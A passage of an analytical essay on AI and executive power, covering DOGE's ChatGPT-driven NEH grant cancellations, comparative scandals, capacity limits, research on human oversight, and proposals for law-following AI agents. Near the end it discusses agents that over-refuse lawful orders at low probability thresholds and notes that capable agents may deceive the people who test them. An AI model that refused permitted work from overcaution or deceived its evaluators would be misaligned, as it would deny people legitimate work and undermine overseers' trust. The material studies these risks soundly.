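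The best-documented case of DOGE using AI concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, archives and museums. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how this happened.

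Congress had made awarding a grant fairly slow. Expert panels and staff assess each application, a council of 26 private citizens advises the chair, and the chair decides. The chair has accepted the council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time. The NEH rarely cancelled a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of cancellations, in which the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

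After Trump ordered agencies to end spending on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), NEH staff rated existing grants by how closely they related to DEI. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had experience managing grants or had worked in government before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and sorted some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants".

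Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. He pasted each short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required an answer that began with yes or no and stayed under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT applied the term. The result was yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes, a project to recover ancient Jewish texts from damaged manuscripts, and a plan to digitise old books with paper flaps, the last on the grounds that it would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

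McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have guessed what answers the two men wanted and given them those. That is possible, but the wording of the question may be enough to explain the results, since almost any work on human culture relates to diversity "at all".

Most of the time saved came from not reading the full applications, and Fox and Cavanaugh could have skipped them without ChatGPT. The spreadsheet had about 1,160 rows of answers. Assessing the full applications at five hours each would have taken one person about 5,800 hours, or nearly three years of work. At two minutes each, one person could have assessed the descriptions in about 39 hours, or one working week.

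The answers may not have affected the outcome much either. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived, so roughly 97 per cent were cancelled. Some of the cancelled grants had no DEI label. Where ChatGPT answered yes, the two men could record a reason for cancelling a grant that NEH staff had found unobjectionable.

The decision legally belonged to the acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Nobody had told him about ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that DOGE should spare the projects whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. They sent the cancellation letters from an address outside the NEH, with McDonald's typed signature. Fox reported that 1,208 of the 1,220 letters to organisations had gone out in one night.

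The president did not choose the grants either, though his orders set the general aim. Fox told McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox had received no pressure from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. Like the aides who might tune a preference model, the two junior employees were using the president's authority, and McDonald had no good way to check whether the pressure was real.

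The government defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out Trump's directives and reduce spending. It also argued that any classification of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's, not its own. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to choose or direct them. Using AI was not itself the violation. The NEH may still cancel a grant on lawful grounds after considering it individually.

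McMahon could establish all this only because she had ordered the government to hand over its records. The government had first produced 27 documents, which it presented as the complete file, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. After her order, it produced about 3,700 more. In an earlier ruling, before she saw those additional documents, she had thought the claim about DOGE's authority was unlikely to succeed.

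The remedy came 13 months after the cancellation letters. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, had taken leave from teaching, as her grant required, to write a book in 2025. She lost the rest of the money that April, and the year ended long before the judgment. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. WTOP News reported that it was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal.

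### Comparing the cases

| | Limit that applied or was lifted | Who really decided | Whom it harmed or helped | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizon, from 1999** | Ministers learned little about a company kept at arm's length | Post Office managers and lawyers | About 1,000 people wrongly prosecuted, and thousands more who repaid false shortfalls | Pressure from MPs, then a group lawsuit decided in 2019 |
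| **Robodebt, 2015–2020** | Automation removed the limit that staff checks had set on the number of debts | The department proposed it and ministers adopted it | Over 400,000 people billed unlawfully; the budget gained briefly | A Federal Court case in 2019 and a class action |
| **Travel ban, 2017** | The White House bypassed the agencies' expertise | The president and a few advisers | Travellers and refugees shut out; supporters got a promised policy after a delay | Courts, from the first weekend; the third version survived |
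| **NEH grants, 2025** | Skipping expert review, with some help from AI, made mass cancellation quick | Two DOGE employees | More than 1,400 grant recipients harmed | A federal judge, in a final ruling after 13 months |

How much attention leaders gave explains little about the cases in this table. British ministers gave too little to Horizon, but Australian ministers gave plenty to Robodebt, and the travel ban was among Trump's first acts as president. What leaders focused on probably mattered more. The Australian ministers looked at expected savings, and nobody with the power to stop Robodebt examined a sample of the debts. A reviewer who checked 200 of them against payslips would have had a good chance of discovering that averaging didn't work.

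Legality better explains how each case ended. Robodebt and the grant cancellations ended because they were unlawful, while the travel ban survived once the government had brought it within the law. But being unlawful was not enough to end a policy. Robodebt was as unlawful in 2016 as in 2019, and it continued because no court had ruled on it.

The speed of outside review best explains how long the harm lasted. Judges intervened within about a day of the travel ban, and the grant recipients had a final ruling in 13 months. Robodebt ran for more than four years before the government conceded the point in court, and the sub-postmasters waited two decades for their judgment. The fast cases were sudden and public, and the people affected had organisations to represent them. In the slow cases, people received separate demands, and each could easily believe the problem was theirs alone. The Post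 Office told some sub-postmasters that nobody else had reported trouble with Horizon.

These are only four cases, and all are famous because something went wrong. Suppose 2 of 100 neglected programmes end in scandal, and 2 of 1,000 closely watched ones. A historian of scandals would find two of each and might conclude that attention makes no difference, although neglect made scandal ten times as likely. The same problem affects conclusions about outside review, because the list would omit any scheme that no court or inquiry examined. It would also omit any faulty system that a minister noticed and quietly had repaired.

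None of the four cases shows a president personally governing through AI, so they can't show whether such a president would be more responsive or more arbitrary. They also give only mixed support to the latent-safeguard argument. Friction protected travellers for ten months in 2017, but checking debts by hand protected Australians only until the checks were automated, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people using ordinary lawyers and without help from ministers.

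A preference model that settled scattered permits and benefit claims would probably resemble Robodebt more than the travel ban, since each applicant would see one refusal and have no reason to suspect a pattern. If the pattern came to light, though, applicants could challenge decisions made by central software together much more easily than decisions by thousands of officials who had each made their own mistakes. McMahon let the grant recipients sue as a group because the same few people had applied one process to all of them, and she didn't have to examine 1,400 separate decisions.

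## Should governments keep some capacity limits on purpose?

Robodebt removed a capacity limit that nobody had thought to protect. Staff used to routinely investigate each mismatch with tax records, and Parliament could have made this compulsory beforehand, for instance by requiring an official to confirm every debt. Several American scholars have suggested or asked about limits of this kind for AI in government. Their ideas differ mainly in which part of a government's work they would slow down.

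### What each limit would restrict

Some would restrict which tools the executive may have. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require the executive branch to get its authorisation before deploying high-capability AI. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should go further and approve individual systems for particular functions, since a general-purpose model can do many jobs. If Congress approved a model for summarising public comments without limiting it to that function, the White House might later use it to predict whether the president would like the agency's reply.

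If federal agencies needed Congress's approval for high-impact uses of AI, Congress would have to approve most uses by category and reserve individual votes for a few dangerous ones, such as software that selects people for prosecution. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in 2025, and Congress usually enacts only a few hundred laws in two years. It could not delegate the approvals to a committee, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must act by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president.

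Others would restrict the decision itself. Rozenshtein's list includes requiring a human in the loop for critical determinations and an explanation of each decision. He thinks a president might interpret such a rule narrowly. For example, a White House could say that software that ranks 10,000 people for deportation has not determined anything, because an officer makes the arrests.

A ban on preference models would restrict what software may take into account. O'Keefe and colleagues ask which government functions are most open to abuse, and one response would be to ban the models only in those functions, though neither they nor Rozenshtein propose a ban. The natural candidates are prosecution, rulings on individual cases, and hiring and firing, where a leader's predicted wishes could be used against particular people.

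Such a ban would be difficult to word. A president may lawfully tell prosecutors to concentrate on fentanyl, and software that ranks cases by that instruction looks much like software that ranks them by what the president would probably want. A workable ban might let the software use statutes, regulations and published instructions, but not anything inferred from speeches or social media posts. The president could still set priorities but would have to state them where voters and courts could read them, which is close to Kagan's condition for accountable presidential control. The ban would not stop human officials from reading the same speeches and guessing what the president wants.

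Barriers between government databases would restrict learning. Rozenshtein's list doesn't include them, but American law already has some. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's records without consent, even to another agency, though it has many exceptions. Amendments from 1988 cover computer matching, in which agencies compare whole sets of records. In general, an agency may not cut someone's benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information and given the person a chance to contest it. A similar rule in Australia would probably have stopped Robodebt, which made recipients do the verifying.

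The 1988 rules exempt law-enforcement agencies that are gathering evidence about named people already under investigation, so they protect the general public from mass searches better than they protect a critic whom the government has already singled out. Barriers to sharing records also make fraud and duplicate payments harder to find. Finding them was the stated purpose of President Trump's March 2025 order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, which told agencies to share unclassified records as freely as the law allowed.

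### Delay that somebody can adjust

O'Keefe and colleagues ask how courts can keep emergency orders effective when AI lets the government act faster than a judge can. The most direct answer is to make the government wait. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes how engineers have already built useful delays, though it studies software and privacy rather than presidents.

The IEX stock exchange sends every trade through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. This delays each trade by 350 microseconds, which IEX says makes the market fairer by removing an advantage of high-frequency traders. An iPhone locks for a minute after five wrong passcode attempts and for an hour after nine. The owner, who usually gets it right within a few tries, hardly notices, but a thief trying every combination makes almost no progress.

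Ohm and Frankle think regulators could impose similar delays. They suggest that a company offering face recognition to the public might have to wait at least four minutes before returning a name. This would keep a stalker from identifying a stranger passing in the street, while someone sorting old photographs would lose little. Regulators could lengthen the delay if four minutes were too short, or make it grow with the number of searches. Ohm and Frankle present this as a way to rebuild the practical barriers Surden described after technology has removed them, and they point out that an adjustable delay can closely match the burden the old barrier imposed.

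In the earlier example of 10,000 visa cancellations, a law that limited the software to 100 cancellations a day, the pace of human staff, would recreate the old barrier exactly, and the government would need 100 days to finish. A three-day wait before any cancellation took effect, long enough for a judge to rule, would be better for both sides, because all 10,000 people would keep their visas until the ruling and the government would lose only three days if it won.

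The three-day wait works only if someone knows about the cancellations in time to go to court. If the agency notified nobody, all 10,000 would take effect together on the third day. A daily limit is more useful against a secret policy, since the first few hundred people to lose their visas could warn the rest. A careful legislature might require notice and a wait in ordinary cases, and a daily limit where secrecy is unavoidable.

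In Ohm and Frankle's examples, the people being delayed can't switch the delay off. Traders can't shorten IEX's cable, and someone guessing an iPhone's passcode can't skip the wait by restarting the phone, because the wait starts over. But a president could have a government's delay switched off if the president's own staff ran the software that enforced it. Lawmakers could instead give control to someone outside that staff, for example by requiring each order to pass through a court's computer system before it took effect.

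### Eight decisions a day or 240

A rule that a person must approve every decision sounds like a limit on volume. It works as one only if it also protects the time spent on each case. Suppose an agency has 500 officials who each work 220 days a year and make eight careful decisions a day:

500 × 220 × 8 = 880,000 decisions a year

If they spend two minutes on each decision instead, an eight-hour day is long enough for 240:

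500 × 220 × 240 = 26,400,000 decisions a year

The same officials can approve 30 times as many decisions under the same rule. Two minutes may be enough to read a software-written summary and click a button. A manager who wanted more approvals could raise the daily target without breaking the rule.

Targets also discourage officials from disagreeing with the software. An official expected to approve 240 cases a day who spends an hour investigating one of them falls 29 cases behind. One principle for real oversight in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is that overriding the software should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric" (a target for the number of cases completed).

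A legal minimum of an hour per case would be easy to evade, because an official could leave a file open without working on it. A limit on approvals per official is easier to enforce, since the system records who approved what. If each official could approve at most eight cases a day, the government could increase the volume only by employing more people, and Congress would have to pay for them. Congress would then regain some of the control over enforcement that it loses when AI replaces staff. Officials would have no reason to hurry under this limit, but they could still be careless and approve all eight cases in 16 minutes.

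An approval rule can have some value as a capacity limit even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Officials who never corrected a decision would still limit how many the government could make. They would also know what the government was doing and could tell someone.

### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly couldn't provide the required oversight (Green 2021). They accepted the software's mistakes and overruled its correct decisions. He also thought the policies could do harm, because an agency could adopt poor software, point to the human reviewer as a safeguard, and avoid responsibility when the software failed.

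This view rests partly on his own 2019 experiment with Yiling Chen, in which people predicted how defendants would behave before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted better than those who didn't, but still significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

Later research supports part of Green's conclusion. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system designed to be fair or an ordinary one that discriminated, and they were equally likely to follow either. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and human oversight did not prevent the ordinary system's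 discrimination.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that these participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases. They rejected it nearly half the time, but no more often when it was biased. A government that measured oversight by how often officials overruled the software would have rated this group highly.

Reviewing the work of AI agents seems no easier. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an agent's work. Participants using a display that listed the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. In a government office, a manager who saw reviewers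 working faster and more confidently might raise the daily target.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably catch agents' errors by checking only their finished work, and that people need to supervise agents while they run. If so, effective supervision takes more human time than most approval rules provide.

Citizens therefore learn little from an official assurance that a person has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines one such assurance, in a public algorithm register's entry for Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers, and calls the assurance "comforting but shaky". Caseworkers may trust Avola too much because they think it merely applies the law. The study maps how oversight could fail but doesn't measure how often it does. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines the provision in the EU's AI Act that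 names this excessive trust, known as automation bias, as a risk, but warning people about a bias won't necessarily cure it.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial in child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied an American county where teams of about five social workers decide each morning which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have only minutes for each report and investigate about 30 per cent. For a random selection of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 estimating how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years.

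The trial covered 4,681 cases. Children had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries in the group where teams could see the score than in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. More of their investigations went to children who were at risk of harm. The teams didn't just follow the score, and notes from their meetings suggest that having it left them freer to think about what had changed in the family.

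Grimon and Mills could not test the algorithm by itself, for legal and practical reasons. They estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but that estimate depends on their statistical assumptions in a way the 21 per cent figure does not. They suggest that the teams did better because they had information the algorithm lacked, including the caller's new allegation, and because they discussed each case as a group.

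These social workers also had a different job from someone who approves a computer's decision, because they made the decision themselves and treated the score as one piece of evidence. The short time they had for each report suggests that an hour per case isn't always necessary, though five people spending ten minutes together use almost an hour of staff time.

Studies of judges have mixed results. *Man and machine* reports that judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time in one study, but that people frequently overruled the software in several others. Some judges did better than the algorithm in one study, while in another, race was one of the predictors of when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias, so the evidence doesn't justify much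 confidence about judges in general.

Frequent overruling does little to show that reviewers reduce errors. Suppose software makes a million decisions and gets 20,000 wrong. Reviewers catch half of those errors, which is a good record, but they also wrongly reverse 1 per cent of the 980,000 correct decisions. They fix 10,000 errors and add 9,800, so the total falls only from 20,000 to 19,800.

The result changes if reviewers can stop a penalty but not impose one. If all million decisions were proposed fines, the reviewers would save 10,000 people from wrongful fines and let 9,800 people off fines they owed. A country that thinks wrongly punishing someone is worse than wrongly sparing someone would accept that trade-off. It would have less reason to accept that trade-off for disability claims, where a reviewer's mistake could leave a disabled person without an income.

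Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and show by research that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process. This would give Congress some of the information it needs for the authorisations that Rozenshtein suggests. But a field trial like the one in child protection might take years, and by then the agency might want to use a different model.

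### Coercion and services

Many people who deal with the government already wait too long, and a compulsory delay would make them wait longer. They would suffer hardship for a safeguard against a danger that most of them would never face. If the 500 officials in the example above could decide 880,000 benefit claims a year and a million people applied each year, the queue would grow by 120,000 claims a year. After three years it would contain 360,000 claims, and a new applicant would wait about five months before anyone opened the file.

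Whether a delay protects someone depends on what the government is about to do. The same two-week wait has very different effects:

| Action | Who mainly bears a two-week wait |
|---|---|
| Granting food benefits | The family, which has no benefit in the meantime |
| Stopping food benefits | The government, which pays for two more weeks |
| Granting a wetlands permit | The applicant, whose building work can't start |
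| Cancelling a student's visa | The government, while the student stays two more weeks |
| Freezing an account used for fraud | The victims, if the suspect moves the money |

Limits make more sense, then, where a government coerces people by detaining, fining or deporting them, or by taking away something they already have, than where it provides a service. The table also shows why limits have to be set by kind of decision rather than by agency, since the same office both grants and stops food benefits. The last row needs an exception, perhaps an immediate freeze that expires unless a judge confirms it within a few days.

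A government could let software grant claims without approval but require a person to decide every refusal. Suppose software could safely grant 700,000 of the million claims. The same 500 officials could then spend nearly three hours on each of the remaining 300,000, with no queue. They would be spending their time on the people whom a mistake could hurt most.

Software will also grant some claims wrongly. At an error rate of 1 per cent, 7,000 people would receive money they weren't entitled to. If the government tried to recover it, it would move from providing a service to coercing people, as it did in Robodebt. It could apply the stricter rules at that point and have an official confirm each debt, or it could accept the loss, which may be cheaper than delaying 700,000 people.

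AI can also help before any money goes out. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of queues in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, notes that AI might reduce the time each applicant needs or let people solve problems without seeing a caseworker. It cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions, provided the chatbot was accurate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags payments that are probably wrong and people correct them. The simulation can't show how busy caseworkers would treat the flags. Neither idea requires giving a leader more control over individual cases.

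Services can still be a means of arbitrary rule. A president could have the software approve applications from friendly states immediately and leave the rest for officials to process. No one would be refused, but opponents would wait five months for what supporters got in a day. Automatic approval therefore needs its own rule, such as requiring the software to process applications in the order they arrive and apply the same published criteria to all of them.

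Limits on government capacity are most valuable where the state can coerce people, but lawmakers don't always put them there. Under the EU's AI Act, two people must separately confirm a match made by remote face recognition or similar technology before anyone acts on it. But the Act lets governments drop that requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under the law.

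### Emergencies and rival states

A leader who can suspend a limit may do so when it would matter. Rozenshtein imagines an attack on the power grid that ends within 48 hours, while the surveillance and financial screening the president ordered in response stay in place for the next crisis. He counts more than 40 continuing national emergencies in the United States and suggests that each declaration lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed.

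Software can do far more in thirty days than human officials can. If it can cancel 10,000 visas in an afternoon, it could cancel 300,000 in a month. A law limiting emergency powers would therefore also have to cap the number of people the government can act against before Congress votes. The law could also require the government to switch off emergency systems and delete the data they collected when the declaration lapses. A president determined to ignore these rules could still do a lot of damage in the first few days.

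Suspending human approval selectively may be more dangerous than suspending it for everyone. If the White House could waive it for any group it chose, it could keep the slow process for its supporters and use the fast one on everyone else. A law could allow waivers only for whole categories of decisions and require the government to publish each waiver. But a carefully drafted category can still target a few people, and courts would have to watch for that.

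Rivalry between states provides another reason to lift limits. Rozenshtein expects advocates of executive AI to argue that America can't wait for Congress while China is developing AI quickly, and he fears that the race could become a permanent emergency. The argument has some force in cyber defence. In his example of an attack on the grid, American software detects the intrusion in 30 milliseconds. A person would need minutes at best to approve a response, and the attacker might have finished by then. Governments could let software block the attack immediately but require a person to order any retaliation.

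The same reasoning doesn't extend to most of what a government does. If China could deport people ten times as fast, keeping deportation hearings would not make the United States less secure. O'Keefe and colleagues ask when congressional oversight conflicts most with executive capacity. It is probably when an adversary is reacting in real time, which happens in cyber defence and combat but hardly ever in a tax audit or an asylum claim. They also ask what special rules should govern military AI used inside the country or against Americans. Without such rules, a government could get around domestic limits by giving the work to the armed forces.

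### Vetoes and *Slaughter*

Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine Congress overriding a president's veto of limits on presidential power. He says both parties want that power when they hold the office. Each party presumably fears it when the other holds the office, so Congress could delay such limits until after the next presidential election. Neither party would then know whose president it was restraining, much as the writer of a constitution in Laussel and Long's model doesn't know whom the constitution will restrain. The sitting president could still veto the bill but would have less reason to.

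Congress can also attach conditions to the money it appropriates. A president who vetoes a spending bill because it forbids preference models in prosecution also loses the rest of the bill's funding. The standoff could shut down much of the government, and Congress might give way first. O'Keefe and colleagues treat it as an open question how far Congress can use this power to control the purchase of AI systems.

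Congress would probably have to win this fight only once if it required the president to get authorisation before using a system. At present, when Congress can't agree, the president may use any system that existing law allows. Under an authorisation rule, the president couldn't use a system until Congress agreed to allow it. Supporters of executive capacity can reasonably object that a divided Congress could then keep government slow by doing nothing, even when most voters want it faster. That objection is weaker if the rule covers only coercive uses.

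*Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets presidents dismiss the heads of agencies such as the FTC at will, raises a constitutional doubt about all these limits. If Congress can't protect such officials from a president who dislikes their decisions, perhaps it also can't forbid the president to direct them through software. The doubt is weaker for limits on staffing, since Congress plainly decides how many officials to pay for. It is also weaker for a rule that a person must sign each deportation order, since the rule doesn't determine whom that person must obey. The doubt is stronger for a ban on preference models, which comes closer to controlling how a president gives instructions.

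Even that ban might survive for rulings on individual cases. Bremer and Eskridge (2026), in *The Unitary Executive and the Due Process State*, argue that a president cannot faithfully execute the laws under which agencies decide cases without impartial officers, so presidential control and impartial adjudication can and must coexist. If they are right, a law that kept the president's predicted wishes out of disability or asylum rulings would help the president perform a constitutional duty. The argument would do little to support such a law for prosecution, which courts usually treat as a central executive function.

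Rozenshtein would like courts to hold that the Constitution lets Congress regulate the executive branch's AI, or that due process requires meaningful human oversight. Whether the current Supreme Court would agree is uncertain. Even if courts upheld a rule requiring human approval, its effect would depend on the reviewers. If a president could dismiss the 20 out of 500 reviewers who refused most often, the other 480 would probably refuse less, and the agency would still be following the rule.

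## Could legal rules and stronger checks do the work of the lost limits?

A government could instead let its capacity grow and protect people by law. The US Supreme Court did something like this for mobile phone records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of armed robberies had obtained 127 days of records for Timothy Carpenter's phone, which gave its approximate location at nearly 13,000 points. Magistrates had approved the requests, but under a statute that required less evidence than a warrant. Five of the nine justices held that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. Chief Justice Roberts stressed how cheap and easy this tracking was compared with older methods. The decision replaced the earlier practical limit, which Justice Alito had described in *Jones*, with a legal one.

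The practical limit did little to protect the people the police most wanted to follow, who under a bad government might be its critics. A warrant requirement protects prominent critics too, because the police need evidence about each person. It also adds work for each target. If an application takes five hours, applying to track 10,000 people takes 50,000 hours. Software that drafted the applications could reduce that time, but the police would still need a reason that a judge accepted.

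### Restoring an earlier balance

The law professor Orin Kerr (2011) had already described this pattern in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. He argues that courts tighten the amendment's limits on unreasonable searches when a new technology gives the police more power, and loosen them when one makes crimes harder to investigate. In 1925 the Supreme Court let the police search a car without a warrant, because a suspect could drive it away while they applied for one. In 2001 it required them to get a warrant before pointing a heat-sensing camera at a house.

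Courts can take a long time to adjust. The Supreme Court decided in 1928 that tapping a telephone line outside someone's home was not a search, and abandoned that view only in 1967. Courts also need someone to bring a case, and people who don't know the government is tracking them can't bring one. Carpenter found out because prosecutors used the records against him. He won his case, but a lower court still upheld his convictions because it found that the investigators had relied in good faith on the law as it then stood.

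*Carpenter* was also a narrow ruling that didn't decide whether the police need a warrant to track a phone in real time or to collect a list of every phone near a particular mast. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office that it didn't think the ruling required a warrant to buy commercially available location data.

Kerr's idea is harder to apply to a president's attention, because people disagree about what the earlier balance was. Opponents of a longer presidential reach can point to the many decades in which no president could follow more than a few dozen issues. Supporters can reply that the Constitution gave one person the executive power in 1789, when the government was tiny, that the bureaucracy later outgrew that person's control, and that AI would restore the balance. The theory explains how courts respond to a change, but a court would still have to choose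 which earlier balance to restore.

### An AI system that refuses unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a substitute for a different protection, officials who refuse orders. AI agents in government would serve the people who direct them, but would refuse both unlawful orders and unlawful methods of carrying out lawful ones.

They contrast this with "AI henchmen", agents that follow the law only when breaking it might get their boss into trouble. Unlike a human official, a henchman risks nothing itself, so its caution depends on how much its boss has to fear. A president who can pardon subordinates and has broad immunity for official acts may have little to fear.

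Older proposals for law-abiding machines involved translating a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can already read statutes and court decisions with some reliability. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agent without giving it any rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation. The agent wouldn't have to obey every law, since constitutional law, criminal law and the basic rules about injuring other people matter much more than rules against jaywalking.

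The hardest question is whose reading of the law the agent would apply. In the case of Robodebt, an agent relying on its own reading of the Social Security Act in 2016 might well have refused to calculate debts from averaged income. An agent that predicted what a court would decide might also have refused, although no court had yet ruled. An agent that accepted the department's reading would have sent the debt letters.

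Each approach has problems. An agent that trusts its own judgment might reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it throughout the government. Predicting how courts would rule ties the agent to a human authority, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore ways of winning a case that have nothing to do with the law, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon.

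The president also has a claim to decide what the law means. Presidents can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, though they usually leave this to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In February 2025 President Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's interpretations as controlling. An AI agent under the same instruction would refuse only what the president already considered unlawful, so it could not act as a check on the president. But O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a law requiring agents to reject the president's interpretation might intrude on presidential authority, and they leave the question open. A reasonable compromise might be for the agent to follow the president's interpretation unless it was confident that a court would reject it.

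Lawmakers would also have to decide how confident the agent must be that an action is unlawful before it refuses. If it refused whenever it estimated a 20 per cent chance of unlawfulness, it would block four lawful actions for every unlawful one among the cases at that threshold. Presidents win elections by promising things whose legality is in dispute, and the third travel ban survived in the Supreme Court by a single vote. A very cautious agent would therefore make government less responsive, but a less cautious one would let more unlawful orders through.

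If every agent followed the courts, a single trial judge might change the behavior of all of them on the same day. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this would amplify any one judge's unusual views and increase the pressure on judges.

### Testing whether it would refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues would require an AI agent to reach a minimum score in an evaluation before anyone could deploy it in a sensitive government role. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for proof that an agent obeys the law even when someone tells it not to.

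Testers could write pairs of orders that differ in one legally important fact. One order might tell the agent to cancel the visas of students who had left their courses, and the other the visas of students who had criticised the president. An agent that was useful but wouldn't help break the law would obey the first order and refuse the second. The testers could then repeat the unlawful order with a claim of emergency or a government lawyer's memo approving it.

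An agent that refused all 1,000 unlawful orders in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, because an agent with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty (0.997^1,000). If officials then gave it 10,000 unlawful orders in a year, it might carry out about 30. Real orders would probably be harder to catch than the test orders, because the people writing them would be trying to get them past the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues add that present training methods don't reliably produce agents that stay within any set of limits, and that more capable agents may be better at deceiving the people who check them.

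For AI agents, knowing the law is a smaller problem than obeying it. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. But a model that knows the law can still break it. The workshop's participants also discussed how hard it is to mark such tests fairly, because the answers may have leaked into a model's training data, the law varies from place to place, and judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their published opinions. Somebody must also decide whether the agent should follow a statute's literal words or its purpose, which may lead to different answers in a contested case. Rozenshtein's doubt about building law-following agents also concerns how to teach a model what "following the law"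 means.

Even a well-tested agent would replace only part of the check that human officials provide. In the earlier illustration, 50 officials who each had a 5 per cent chance of resisting gave a 92 per cent chance that at least one would. Fifty copies of one AI model would be closer to one such chance than to 50, because they would probably all misread an order in the same way. An aide could also keep rephrasing an order that the agent had refused, whereas a human official would remember the earlier attempts and could tell someone about them. If each new wording had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65 per cent of the time.

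### Helping courts and Congress keep up

Courts need time to act, and ruling faster would make up for some of the time they have lost. Suppose the software in the earlier example needs four hours to cancel the 10,000 visas. A judge who takes three days to rule would be too late to save any of them. With AI tools to help sort the evidence and compare earlier cases, the judge might rule in three hours, and 2,500 people would keep their visas. But courts can't reliably act faster than software, so they would still need the power to make the government wait.

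Rozenshtein proposes giving judges technical training and access to court-appointed AI experts. In their research agenda on AI in the executive branch, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether courts with their own expertise would still have good reason to defer to the executive's expertise. They would probably have less reason to, at least on technical questions. Judges might still defer on national security, where much of the reason for deference is secrecy or respect for the president's constitutional role.

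O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically. This would help restore the protection that delay provided, because the software could reverse all 10,000 cancellations on the day of the ruling, without waiting for officials to pass the order on. But it would have to identify whom each order covered, since in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court limited judges' power to protect people who haven't sued. Many orders also require interpretation. A judge might tell an agency to stop cancelling visas "without individual consideration", and the software would need someone to decide what counts as consideration.

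Congress mainly loses disclosure, since an AI system won't report an abuse unless somebody designs it to. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether such systems could automatically report suspected abuses to Congress, update committees in real time or answer subpoenas. Rozenshtein would also restore the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical matters until Congress defunded it in 1995, and hire more AI experts at the Congressional Research Service.

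Committees could probably cope with the number of reports. If software made a million decisions a year and wrongly reported 1 per cent of them, reading those 10,000 reports at ten minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, roughly one employee's working year. The harder problem is that a committee might not want to act. A human whistleblower who gets nowhere with a committee can go to a journalist or to the opposition, but software sends its reports only to the recipients someone has chosen. Sending them to the leaders of both parties would help, because the minority could at least object publicly.

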